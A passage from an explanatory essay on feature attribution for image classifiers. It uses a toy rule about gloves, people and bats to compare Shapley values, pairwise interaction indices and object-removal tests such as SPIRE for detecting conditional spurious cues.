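The Shapley values exclude 58 of the 64 rules, and adding the leave-one-out scores of 1, 0, 0 excludes five more, leaving only the bat rule. But computing the exact Shapley values required the model's answers to all eight pictures. Those answers are the rule, so with three features it would be simpler to print the table. The case for a summary is stronger with thousands of features, when nobody could compute or read the full table, but then there are also far more rules to distinguish.

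### Comparing scores across photographs

A defender of single scores has a good reply, which is that nobody should infer a rule from one photograph. These are the bat rule's Shapley values for every picture, again with an empty baseline:

| In the picture | Output | Glove | Person | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, glove, bat | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Person, glove | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Person, bat | 0 | 0 | −½ | ½ |
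| Glove, bat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bat only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person only, glove only or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In photographs that contain a glove, the glove's score is ½ if a person is present and 0 otherwise, whereas the additive model would give it ½ in all of them. An engineer who plotted the glove's scores over many such photographs would see two levels, which no additive model could produce with a fixed baseline. Colouring the points by whether a person was present would separate the two levels, while colouring them by whether a bat was present would leave both levels in each group. The person's scores would also show the reversal, since they are +½ in photographs with a glove but no bat and −½ in those with a bat but no glove.

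Splitting by a feature answers most of the objection about single photographs, and it needs no new kind of score. Its main limitation is that the engineer must know which feature to split by. With three named objects, she can try them all. A real image model's inputs are pixels, so she can split by person only if someone has labelled the people. If the context were something nobody had thought to label, such as the camera angle or the colour of the grass, she would see the two levels without learning what separated them. If the glove counted only with a person *and* a stadium, splitting by one feature at a time would show only part of that condition.

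The split also needs enough photographs on both sides. Only nine of the COCO test photographs described earlier show a glove without a person, which may be too few to reveal a separate level when the scores are noisy.

Even when the split is right, the bat's score doesn't reliably show that the bat is irrelevant in pictures with both a person and a bat. When all three objects are present, the bat scores ½, although removing it from that picture changes nothing. This happens because the empty baseline also removes the person. If the engineer instead used a baseline that kept the person and removed only the glove and the bat, the glove would score 1 and the other two objects 0 for the same photograph. For a picture with a glove and a bat but no person, the bat would score 1 and the others 0. These two sets of scores describe the rule very well, but to choose such a baseline, she would already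 have to suspect that the person was the feature to hold fixed.

### How far the impossibility theorem reaches

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit on what anyone can learn from one example's scores. The theorem concerns a person who uses the scores to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour, for instance whether changing a certain feature would change the output. It covers any scoring method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and common forms of SHAP.

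Someone who ignored the scores and said "yes" at random 70% of the time would be right in 70% of the cases where "yes" was correct and 30% of the cases where "no" was correct. The two rates add up to 100% however often the person says "yes." Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over models, no way of reading the scores achieves a higher total.

The reason is related to completeness, which requires the scores to account for the whole difference in the model's output between the photograph and the baseline. The scores therefore depend on the model's behaviour far from the photograph as well as near it. Two models can behave differently near the photograph and still have identical scores, because differences elsewhere cancel out the effect on the scores. The proof therefore assumes, roughly, that the class of models is flexible enough to include such pairs and that the inputs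 leave room for these offsetting differences. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, neural networks are easily flexible enough.

The theorem does not cover linear models, features with only a few possible values, or SHAP in the conditional form that Lundberg and Lee originally defined. It also does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete, though the gradient does correctly predict the effect of a small enough change. The bat rule is outside the theorem because its three features are on/off, but a network that reads pixels could be covered. The match between the bat rule and ½g + ½b is still a small example of the same kind of failure.

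The theorem has two other limits that matter more for the dispute about single scores. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that no way of reading the scores works for some models, but not that this is true of the networks people actually train. It also concerns the scores for one example, so it doesn't address the defender's proposal to compare many photographs. The preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), lists identifying spurious features among the tasks affected. It recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly.

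Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of candidate models than the prediction alone did. By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree (a chain of yes/no questions), but informative when the tree must be shallow. The bat rule is a very shallow tree. Its first question is whether there is a person, and its second is about either the glove or the bat. SHAP scores could therefore be informative to an engineer who already knew the model was this simple, but she would not know that about an image network.

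Their work concerns data in tables, not images, and their standard for an "informative" explanation is demanding. The explanation must reduce the complexity of the whole set of candidate models, so it could exclude many models and still fail. Most engineers would therefore not need to accept a verdict as strong as theirs, that current explanations of complex models are "meaningless" without further assurances.

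*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a separate problem. When features tend to occur together, as gloves and people do, several models may fit the data about equally well while relying on different features. The paper proves that no ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete. An engineer who retrained the bat classifier might find that the glove and the person had swapped places in the ranking, even though each set of scores was correct for its own model.

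Günther and colleagues suggest two remedies. The developer can disclose that the model is simple or changes only gradually, or can vouch that an explanation holds throughout a region around the example. The second would make a score more trustworthy, but a conditional rule limits how much it could reveal. An explanation that held for every photograph similar to one of a batter at the plate would still cover mostly photographs with people in them, and would correctly credit the glove in all of those.

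## The case for scoring pairs and groups of features

An engineer can see how the bat model treats gloves by splitting the glove's scores by whether a person is present, but only if she thinks to check for a person. A score for "glove with person" would point her to that split. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives an example from outside image recognition, a network trained on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. Scores for single features showed that the drug Venetoclax mattered most and that its contribution varied from sample to sample, but not why it varied. Interaction scores traced part of the variation to the other drug in the pair. The model had learned a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, which agreed with outside data.

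Researchers have proposed several such scores, known as *interaction indices*. The main ones give the same pair scores for the bat rule, but they differ for rules that are only slightly more complicated.

### One pair at a time

The indices based on Shapley values start from the interaction between two features while the rest of the picture stays fixed. Computing it takes a comparison of four pictures: both features, each one alone, and neither. With three objects, each pair has two possible settings for the rest of the picture:

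| Pair | Rest of the picture | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glove, person | no bat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Glove, person | bat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Person, bat | no glove | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Person, bat | glove | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Glove, bat | no person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Glove, bat | person | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *Shapley interaction index*, which the game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published in 1999, averages these results over the settings. The weights come from treating the pair as a single player and adding the players in random order. Here the two settings get equal weight, so the scores are +1 for glove with person, −1 for person with bat and 0 for glove with bat.

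*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) weights the settings differently. It also adds the features in random order, but makes the comparison just before the first member of the pair is added. The setting without the third object therefore gets a weight of ⅔, and the setting with it gets ⅓. Since the two settings agree for every pair in the bat rule, the scores are again +1, −1 and 0. The index also gives each feature its own score, equal to its effect in an otherwise empty picture: 0 for the glove, 0 for the person and 1 for the bat.

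The person's Shapley value was zero because it combined half of the +1 with half of the −1. The pair scores keep the two separate. They also narrow down the possible rules, since six yes/no rules share the Shapley values ½, 0, ½, but only the bat rule has these Shapley–Taylor scores.

As with Shapley values, the summary becomes more useful as the number of objects grows. Ten objects have 1,024 combinations but only 55 scores for single objects and pairs.

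### What the axioms buy

For single features, four axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value: linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and completeness, which this literature calls *efficiency*. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that these axioms no longer determine a unique answer when extended to pairs and groups. Each index therefore needs a further requirement, which affects what its scores mean.

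Grabisch and Roubens used a *recursive* axiom, under which the score for glove with person equals the glove's Shapley value when the person is always present minus its Shapley value when the person is always absent. The score therefore measures how much the glove's credit depends on whether the person is present, which is very close to the definition of conditional reliance.

Adding the pair scores to the Shapley values breaks efficiency, the requirement that the scores sum to the model's output. In a photograph of a person and a glove without a bat, the Shapley values of ½ and ½ already account for the output of 1, and the pair's +1 brings the total to 2. With all three objects present, the total is right only because the +1 and −1 cancel.

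Dhamdhere and colleagues restore efficiency. Their scores for the full photograph are 0, 0, 1, +1, −1 and 0, which add up to the output of 1. Their additional axiom keeps joint effects out of single-feature scores, so the glove's own score is 0 and all of its influence appears in the pair scores. But if the engineer asks only for singles and pairs, any effect that needs three or more features also ends up in the pair scores. Tsai and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the largest groups the engineer asks for.

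Their own index, *Faith-Shap*, treats the scores as a formula for predicting the model's output on pictures with some features removed. It chooses the scores that minimize the weighted squared error, while requiring the formula to match the model on the empty and the full picture. With single features only, this gives the Shapley values. For the bat rule these are ½, 0, ½, which predict ½ for a bat alone, where the model outputs 1, and are wrong by ½ on four of the eight pictures. With pairs allowed, Faith-Shap gives the same six scores as Shapley–Taylor and gets every picture right. This is the best argument for pair scores, because the engineer who checked only photographs from a game wrongly predicted the model's answers to other pictures.

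### Integrated gradients, applied twice

*Integrated Hessians*, the method of Janizek and colleagues, extends integrated gradients to pairs of features. (A Hessian is a function's table of second derivatives.) It first computes the glove's integrated gradient, which is ½·g·p for the bat formula. It then applies integrated gradients to that score as if it were a model's output, which splits the ½ into ¼ for the glove and ¼ for the person. The person's ¼ is the glove–person interaction. Starting from the person gives another ¼, so each ordered pair has its own entry. The two entries for person and bat are −¼ each.

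The remainder is each feature's *main effect*, which is ¼ for the glove, 0 for the person and ¾ for the bat. All the entries add up to 1, so the method keeps completeness. But a glove on its own never changes this model's answer, so its main effect of ¼ is hard to interpret, and the person's main effect of 0 still results from a cancellation.

Janizek and colleagues show the benefit of scoring pairs with a rule that gives a high output when exactly one of two features is present. Integrated gradients gives the same scores whether a picture has both features or neither. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction only when both are present.

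A ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at corners. Its second derivative is zero on each piece and undefined at the corners, so the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with *SoftPlus*, a curve that rounds off the corner, without retraining the network. The parameter β controls how closely SoftPlus follows ReLU.

The two-unit bat network shows that this choice can matter a lot. Raising β from 10 to 100 hardly changes the glove–person entries, which stay near 0.17, but moves the person–bat entries from −0.625 to −6.25. The person–bat score grows in size without limit as the smoothed network gets closer to the real one, because the path from the empty picture runs exactly along the bat unit's corner. If the bat's signal is slightly stronger or weaker than the person's, the path stays on one side of the corner, and the score shrinks towards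 zero as β rises. The network's answers to the eight pictures barely change in either case.

This is an extreme case, but Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with SoftPlus. In *H-Sets*, they report that it produced noisy interaction patterns in image classifiers, and they use a different smoothing function.

### Groups instead of pairs

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, separate whether features interact from how much the interacting group contributes, two questions that the other indices combine. To detect an interaction, their method, *Archipelago*, makes the four-picture comparison in just two settings, one with the rest of the photograph intact and one with the rest blanked out, then squares the two results and averages them. To measure the group's contribution, it runs the model on the group alone against a blank background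 and subtracts the output for the blank picture.

To make the scores add up, Archipelago requires groups that do not overlap. For a model such as x₁x₂ + x₃, this gives two easily read scores, one for the pair and one for x₃. In the bat rule, the method detects two pairs, glove with person and person with bat. Because both include the person, it merges them into one group of three objects with a score of 1. The engineer learns that the three objects belong together, but not that the person switches the model from one cue to the other. Squaring has also removed the difference in sign. Archipelago is poorly suited to rules in which one context object controls two cues, though she could still use its detection step to find which pairs to examine.

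### Tests on images

Interaction methods have done well in several image experiments, but most of them don't measure whether a reader could recover a conditional rule.

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, compared methods for ranking image patches. They took ImageNet pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, blanked them, and revealed the patches in the order each method gave. With 4% of the patches visible, the classifier's accuracy was 90% using their method, *MoXI*, 25% using Shapley values, 4% using attention rollout and 2% using Grad-CAM. The last two methods make heat maps from a network's internal signals. In a picture of a duck, the other methods chose patches of the duck, many of which carried the same information, while *MoXI* also chose some of the sea.

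The result is good evidence that the patches with the highest individual scores can make a poor group. It is weaker evidence about explanation, because at each step MoXI reveals the patch that most raises the model's confidence, which is almost what the test measures. If this procedure were applied to whole objects in the bat photograph, it would choose the bat first, because the bat alone is enough for the model to answer yes. The version of MoXI that removes patches would choose the glove, because removing it changes the answer to no. Each choice is correct for its own question, but neither includes the person.

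Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, extend the idea to detectors and include a spurious cue. They trained a detector on a set of images, 70% of which had a small square beside the object's box, and the detector came to rely on both the object and the square. In their aeroplane example, two existing methods highlighted only the square, while theirs highlighted both. But a map highlighting both would look the same whether the square counted only alongside the object or added evidence on its own.

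Mehrotra and colleagues look for groups of interacting pixels and combine their scores into one saliency map. They tested the method on sets of 1,000 correctly classified images, replacing the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measuring how far accuracy fell. On ImageNet, their method scored 0.26 to 0.38 across four networks, compared with 0.06 to 0.30 for integrated gradients. The gap was much smaller on a collection of bird photographs, at 0.60 to 0.65 compared with 0.56 to 0.61.

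This method's axioms do not suit the bat rule. They require every group's score to be at least zero and at least as high as the score of any smaller group inside it. In the bat rule, adding a person to a picture of a bat lowers the output from 1 to 0. The method could register the glove–person interaction, but it cannot represent a context object that makes the model ignore its target.

Tsang and colleagues used human-labeled object outlines from COCO to test whether each method gave high scores to the segments that belonged to the class the network had predicted. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, Archipelago scored 0.919, integrated gradients 0.786, Shapley–Taylor 0.626 and the Shapley interaction index 0.530. The test assumes that a good explanation highlights the object itself. In a photograph with a person, a faithful explanation of the bat model would highlight the glove,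 which this test would count as a mistake.

### Too many groups

The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. An image divided into 50 segments has 1,225 pairs of segments and about a quadrillion combinations, and the exact Shapley-based indices average over the combinations. Janizek and colleagues tried to estimate the Shapley interaction index by sampling for a network with 500 inputs, but stopped when they calculated that 1,000 examples would take about 1,000 hours. Mehrotra and colleagues call Faith-Shap impractical at the scale of images.

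One reply is to examine fewer settings. Archipelago does this and needs only about 2,550 model outputs for 50 segments. In a test on four artificial functions with 40 inputs each, it ranked the true interactions perfectly on all four, while both Shapley-based indices did no better than chance on three. One of those three included a condition that, much like the bat rule, required two features to be present and another absent. However, Tsang and colleagues designed these functions around the settings that Archipelago examines, so the comparison favours it.

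Another reply is that most interactions are probably zero. *SPEX* (2025) uses this assumption to find the important ones from a limited number of masked inputs, with methods developed for correcting transmission errors. It handles more than 1,000 features on text tasks and outperformed earlier methods at predicting how a language model's output changes when words are missing. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is similarly accurate with about a tenth as many calls to the model, but it is less suitable when a group of features matters and the smaller groups inside it do not.

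SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. Sparsity seems a reasonable assumption when the features are named objects, because the bat rule has at most five terms whether the scene contains three objects or a thousand. The assumption is harder to justify when the features are image patches. If a person covers 200 patches and a glove covers 10, their interaction involves 2,000 pairs of patches, and hiding one patch of the person may change nothing because the others still show a person. Success on text therefore doesn't guarantee success on images. Dividing the picture into objects first would help, but the engineer would then depend on the division being right.

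### When the indices disagree

The indices agree about the bat rule because it contains no three-way interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the two Shapley-based pair scores always match in such cases. Suppose instead that a model answers yes only when a glove, a person and a stadium are all present, or that it answers yes when any two of them are. In a photograph with all three, an engineer who asks for single and pair scores would get:

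| Index | All three needed: each single | All three needed: each pair | Any two enough: each single | Any two enough: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | ⅓ | 0 |

Shapley–Taylor attributes the any-two rule entirely to pairs, while Faith-Shap gives pairs a score of zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider zero unreasonable for such a rule, which they regard as all about interaction. Like the person's Shapley value of zero, this score comes from effects that cancel when averaged. Two of the objects have an interaction of +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present. But Shapley–Taylor also has a problem here, because it gives the two rules identical scores.

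Computing the three-way score as well removes the ambiguity in Shapley–Taylor but makes the explanation longer. In general, an index that stops at pairs can hide a three-way condition, just as single scores can hide a two-way one. An engineer who finds a strong pair should still check whether it stays strong when other objects are added or removed.

The choice of baseline can also hide an interaction. The baseline that kept the person and removed only the glove and the bat was the most informative for single scores, but it is the wrong choice for pair scores. With the person in both the photograph and the baseline, the model's output depends on the glove throughout, and every pair scores 0. Every pair also scores 0 with an empty baseline if the photograph shows a glove and a bat but no person. A pair score can reveal the person's role only when the comparison includes pictures both with and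 without the person.

Sumiyasu and colleagues warn that removing part of an image by filling it with black or an average colour can also introduce a new feature, which changes the interactions. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, they avoid using a fill colour by excluding the hidden patches from the network's computation.

### Reading the scores

Even correct scores need interpretation. The −1 for person with bat only cancels the bat's own +1, but a reader might conclude that the two together count as evidence against a bat. To get from the six Shapley–Taylor scores to the rule "glove if there is a person, otherwise bat", she has to add up the right terms for each combination of objects, which means rebuilding the table of answers.

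Tsang and colleagues make a similar complaint about text. In a negative film review, "bad" and "awful" can have a positive interaction because the second word adds less than it would alone. They argue that people expect a negative score for two negative words, and Archipelago gives one. Archipelago's method for scoring a pair by itself would give person with bat a 0, the model's output for that combination. This is easier to understand than −1, but it no longer shows that the person made the model stop using the bat.

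Papers on newer methods recognise this problem. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), which scores interactions in models that match pictures with captions, includes a separate guide to reading its visualisations. *SPEX* lists human understanding among its open questions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that one evaluation of SPEX compared its output with words people had marked as relevant. Because the annotations were a flat list, they could confirm that SPEX had found the right words, but not that its combinations made sense to a reader. A more useful test would give people the interaction scores for a few photographs and ask them to predict the model's answer to a new photograph, such as one of a glove alone on a bench.

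## The case for testing by adding and removing objects

Instead of predicting how the bat model would respond to a glove on a bench, an engineer who can run the model can take a photograph of a fielder with a glove, cover the fielder, and see what the model outputs. On this view of explanation, she can test in general whether a model relies on an object by adding or removing it, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, and counting how often the answer changes.

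Plumb and colleagues make the case for this approach with SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and Repair), a method that looks for spurious cues and then retrains the model to rely on them less. They argue partly that counting changed answers takes less labour than reading saliency maps. Someone has to interpret the map for every picture and then decide whether those judgements add up to a pattern, whereas a count summarises many pictures in a single number.

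The judgements can also be wrong. For the tennis-racket photograph described earlier, a plain gradient map seemed to show that the person did not affect the model's answer, but editing the picture showed that the person did.

### Counting changed answers

For each pair of a target and a possible spurious cue, SPIRE sorts the pictures by whether they contain both objects, only the target, only the cue, or neither. The person is the spurious cue in the racket example but the context object in the bat rule. SPIRE then removes the cue from the pictures with both objects and measures how often the model's answer about the target changes. The right answer stays the same because the target is still in the picture.

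To remove an object, Plumb and colleagues fill its bounding box with flat grey, except for any part that belongs to the target. If the target is a racket, it stays visible when they remove the player holding it.

The researchers tested a ResNet18, a small and widely used image network, trained to name the objects in COCO photographs. Hiding the people changed its answer about rackets in 63% of the pictures that contained both people and rackets. They ran the same test on about 2,700 pairs of classes, covering every pair with at least 25 training pictures containing both objects. Across these pairs, hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other in a median of 7.7% of pictures and a mean of 10.0%. Only 29 pairs reached 40%, their cut-off for calling something a pattern.

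Counting which objects appear together would have missed some of the 29. People are in 54% of COCO's toothbrush pictures and in 54% of all its pictures, so a person is no evidence of a toothbrush, yet hiding people often changed the model's answer about the toothbrush. The presence of a cat also made the model less likely to report a tie. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 pictures and controlled how strongly the target and the cue were correlated. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the resulting models were hardly less accurate on balanced test pictures even when the correlation was nearly perfect. A correlation in the training data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, which is a good reason to test the model itself.

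### The interaction in the racket figures

Plumb and colleagues also report how accurate the classifier is on unedited photographs from the four groups. Their figures give these rates for reporting a racket:

| In the picture | Model reports a racket |
|---|---|
| Racket and person | 86.6% |
| Racket only | 41.2% |
| Person only | about 0.5% |
| Neither | about 0% |

The person adds 45.4 points when there is a racket and about 0.5 when there isn't. Plumb and colleagues call these differences the recall gap and the hallucination gap. They do not subtract the second from the first, but doing so gives an interaction of about 45 points between person and racket.

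That number is calculated from sets of photographs that differ in more than the presence of a person. A racket on its own may fill the frame or lie flat on a table. The pictures may also come from different sources. Since 99% of COCO's racket pictures include a person, few remain for the racket-only group, and Plumb and colleagues added pictures from Google Images to groups that were too small until each had at least 30. If the racket-only group had just 30 pictures, the standard error of the 41.2% would be about 9 percentage points.

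The interaction may also disappear when measured in log-odds. With a racket in the picture, a person multiplies the odds of a "racket" answer by about 9. The same factor would apply without a racket if the model reported a racket in about one in 1,800 pictures with neither object. Plumb and colleagues found false alarms only in pictures with people, but telling a rate that low from zero would take several thousand pictures. The published rates are therefore compatible with a model that adds the evidence from the racket and the person in log-odds.

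Small differences near zero also matter because some groups of pictures are very large. The classifier is right on 99.5% of the pictures with a person and no racket, but that group accounts for roughly 40% of its errors.

### What a test of one cue misses

Suppose the engineer applies SPIRE's test to the bat rule, with the glove as the cue. She removes the glove from each photograph that contains both a bat and a glove. Her result is again q, the share of these photographs that contain a person. In an archive where q is 30%, the glove falls below the 40% cut-off, even though it determines the answer in three out of ten of these photographs.

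In COCO she would probably make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model relies on gloves everywhere. Nearly all of COCO's glove pictures include a person, and if the same is true of its pictures with both a bat and a glove, the test would flag the glove immediately.

Lowering the cut-off helps only with the first problem. A result of 30% is still about four times the median, so she could decide to investigate it. But the figure would be the same whether the model used only large gloves or only gloves near the centre of the picture.

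Testing the person as a second cue does not identify the rule either. Removing the person from a picture with a bat changes the model's answer only if the picture has no glove. The engineer would learn that gloves and people both matter in some pictures, which would also be true of a model that used each separately.

Starting from pictures with both objects can also hide a model's reliance on gloves. A model that answered yes to a glove *or* a bat would never change its answer when she removed the glove, because the bat would be enough. She would discover the reliance by adding a glove to a picture with neither object. SPIRE can do this by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another. Plumb and colleagues used such edits in a broader check, which moves pictures between any two of the four groups that differ by one object.

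They also suggest the remedy for the conditional case. Their test is an instance of a general recipe: take pictures from group X, apply change Y, and measure how often the prediction changes. As future work, they propose defining X by several objects, some present and some absent. For the bat rule, it is enough to split the pictures by whether they contain a person:

| Edit | Answers changed, person present | Answers changed, no person | All pictures, 30% with a person |
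|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the glove from a picture with glove and bat | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Add a glove to a picture with neither | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Remove the bat from a picture with glove and bat | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Add a bat to a picture with neither | 0% | 100% | 70% |

The two middle columns together give the rule. The last column suggests that the model gives some weight to gloves and more to bats, which is wrong for every picture.

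### Crossing the cue with the context

To fill in the middle columns from natural photographs, the engineer needs enough pictures of each kind, but COCO has very few that show a glove without a person. She can instead edit one photograph that shows a glove, a person and a bat, removing one, two or all three objects to make the other seven combinations. The viewpoint, lighting and background stay the same across the edited versions, whereas they always differ between groups of natural photographs.

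The smallest useful test keeps the bat in every picture and varies whether the glove and the person are present. This takes four pictures: the original, one without the glove, one without the person, and one without either.

Repeating the test with the bat removed gives the engineer the full set of eight pictures, including those she needs to check whether the person's effect reverses. To see a reversal, she has to record the direction of each change, since SPIRE counts changes from yes to no and from no to yes in the same way. She should also keep the model's scores along with its decisions, to check whether the interaction depends on the scale on which it is measured.

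The result would help her choose pictures for repairing the model. When a cue usually appears with its target in COCO, SPIRE makes new training pictures by taking pictures that contain both and removing either the target or the cue. If the original pictures also contain a person, the bat model would train on pictures of a person with only a bat and a person with only a glove, the two combinations it gets wrong. If they contain no person, the new pictures would be ones it already classifies correctly.

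SPIRE's repair has had moderate success on real patterns. Across the 29 pairs in COCO, retraining reduced the difference in accuracy between pictures with and without the cue by an average of 14.2% when the target was present and 28.1% when it was absent. Mean average precision on ordinary COCO pictures fell slightly, from 64.1 to 63.7. Plumb and colleagues did not split these results by a third object, so the results do not show how well the repair works for a conditional cue.

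### The price of the crossed test

An interaction is harder to estimate than an average effect. A post on a statistics blog, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), gives the derivation. Suppose N pictures are split equally among the four combinations of glove and person, and the model's outputs within each combination have a standard deviation of σ. The glove's average effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 pictures each, so its standard error is

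√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 pictures each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect. For yes/no answers, σ is at most 0.5, so with 400 pictures the standard error is at most 5 percentage points for the average effect and 10 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's maximum standard error to 5 points would take 1,600 pictures.

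The 16 in the post's title comes from the further assumption that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, as when a cue adds 25 points in one context and 15 in the other. The bat rule is much easier to test. If half the pictures contain people, the glove's average effect is 50 points and the interaction is 100, so the same number of pictures measures both with the same relative precision. An engineer who already suspects that the person matters can confirm a rule this stark with few pictures, but a fairly large test could miss a mild dependence on context.

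These figures assume groups of equal size. The COCO test set has only nine photographs with a glove and no person, so the standard error for that group could be as high as 17 points, however many pictures the other groups had.

Finding an unsuspected context is harder because there are many more combinations to test. COCO's 80 classes form 6,320 ordered pairs of target and cue, but 492,960 ordered triples of target, cue and context. The interaction between glove and person is the same whichever one counts as the context, so half as many crossed tests, 246,480, would cover all the triples.

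The computing time is manageable. With 25 photographs per test and four versions of each, the model would process about 25 million pictures. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 takes 0.033 seconds to process 128 pictures on a consumer graphics card. At that speed the whole search would take less than two hours, plus the time to load and edit the pictures.

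The search would run out of photographs first. Fewer than half of the ordered pairs had the 25 training pictures that Plumb and colleagues required, and far fewer triples would have that many. Even if no interactions existed, a search with a 5% risk of error in each test would report about 12,000 false alarms.

A more practical plan would start with SPIRE's results. Combining each of its 29 pairs with each of the other 78 classes would take 2,262 tests, but would miss any conditional cue that fell below the cut-off. For weaker pairs, the engineer could look for something that distinguishes the pictures where the model's answer changed from the rest, perhaps using methods that search for groups of failures.

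All of these tests depend on knowing where the objects are. COCO includes hand-drawn outlines of objects, but most datasets do not. Plumb and colleagues studied a classifier that had learned to use brightly coloured stickers in photographs of skin lesions. To find the stickers, they grouped regions by colour and labelled the groups by hand. This method found 86.7% of the stickers, and 99.0% of what it marked was correct. Finding people or gloves would require a trained segmentation model, because they vary far more in colour than stickers do.

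### Grey boxes and repainted backgrounds

Covering a person with a grey rectangle also adds an object that may never have appeared in the model's training data. The model's answer could change because of the rectangle and not because the person is gone.

Jain and colleagues show how serious this can be. They blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs. Even when they started with the patches that mattered least, a ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions, often to classes such as "crossword puzzle" that resemble a pattern of black squares. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the content. Other fill colours gave similar results, as did a ResNet-18, the type of network that SPIRE examined. Blurring the patches instead reduced the problem, but a blurred object can still be recognisable.

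They also removed people from 21,634 COCO photographs and checked the predictions for all the other objects. Blacking out the people changed a ResNet-50's predictions more than skipping the same patches changed a vision transformer's. The black shapes could have caused the difference, but the ResNet may also rely more heavily on people as a cue, which is what a removal test is supposed to measure.

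Retraining a ResNet on pictures with patches removed made it much less sensitive to missing patches. But the engineer would be testing a different model, which might not use the same cues as the original. The bias was weaker for very large patches, which is somewhat reassuring because one box over one object is more like a large patch than like scattered squares.

Plumb and colleagues offer several checks of their own, including the low median. If grey boxes regularly confused the model, hiding an object would change far more than 7.7% of answers in a typical pair. But this isn't a matched comparison, because a box over a tennis player is probably larger than a box over most other objects. Covering an equal area of background in the same photographs would be a fairer control.

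A second check uses natural photographs with no grey boxes. For most of the 29 pairs, the model's accuracy on photographs with and without the cue differed in the direction expected if the model relied on the cue. Natural photographs have other confounders, but they avoid any effect of the boxes themselves, so agreement between the two tests is better evidence than either one alone. In the controlled training sets, tests that removed objects with grey boxes, painted over them or pasted them in all showed stronger reliance as the correlation became more extreme.

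The sizes of the effects agree less well than their directions. If hiding people changed only "yes" answers to "no", the model would report a racket in about 24% of the edited pictures (86.6 − 63), compared with 41.2% of the natural pictures of a racket without a person. The boxes may account for the difference, or a racket in a player's hand may be harder to recognise than one photographed alone. The 63% is good evidence that the model uses people, but the figure partly reflects how the people were removed.

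*Inpainting*, which fills the gap with a plausible background, is an obvious improvement. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz did this for all 80 COCO classes in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018), using a network trained to remove objects. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports a test that paints out the target instead and treats any remaining accuracy as a sign of reliance on the surroundings. Under the bat rule, that accuracy would be the share of bat pictures with both a glove and a person, so it too would vary between archives.

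Inpainting introduces its own bias because the software fills the hole to suit the rest of the scene. *Visual Jenga* (2025) uses this tendency to judge how strongly the surroundings predict an object. It masks the object, has a generative model fill the hole, and looks at how much the results vary. In the bat test, if the software masks a fielder's glove and paints in another glove, the answer will not change, and the engineer will underestimate the glove's effect. This is more likely with a fielder in the picture than with an empty bench, so it could hide the interaction she is looking for.

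Newer editing tools take a written instruction, and researchers have started to measure their side effects. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this for an image editor that removes one object from each picture. The study tests models that answer questions about images rather than classifiers, but it includes a control that SPIRE lacks. The researchers ran 500 pictures through the editor a second time with the instruction to change nothing. When the model answered before explaining itself, removing an object changed 9.4% of its answers and the empty edit changed 3.6%. When it reasoned first, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Removal had a real effect in both cases, but without the control, an engineer would have attributed too many changes to the missing object.

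Three people checked a sample of the edits and judged that the right object was gone in 93.3% of cases, but automatic filters had already discarded about 60% of the candidates. The filters rejected any picture in which more than a fifth of the pixels had changed, which would exclude many photographs of a batter who fills the frame. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a more targeted check that a large person could pass, because it requires enough change inside the outline of the chosen object and very little outside it.

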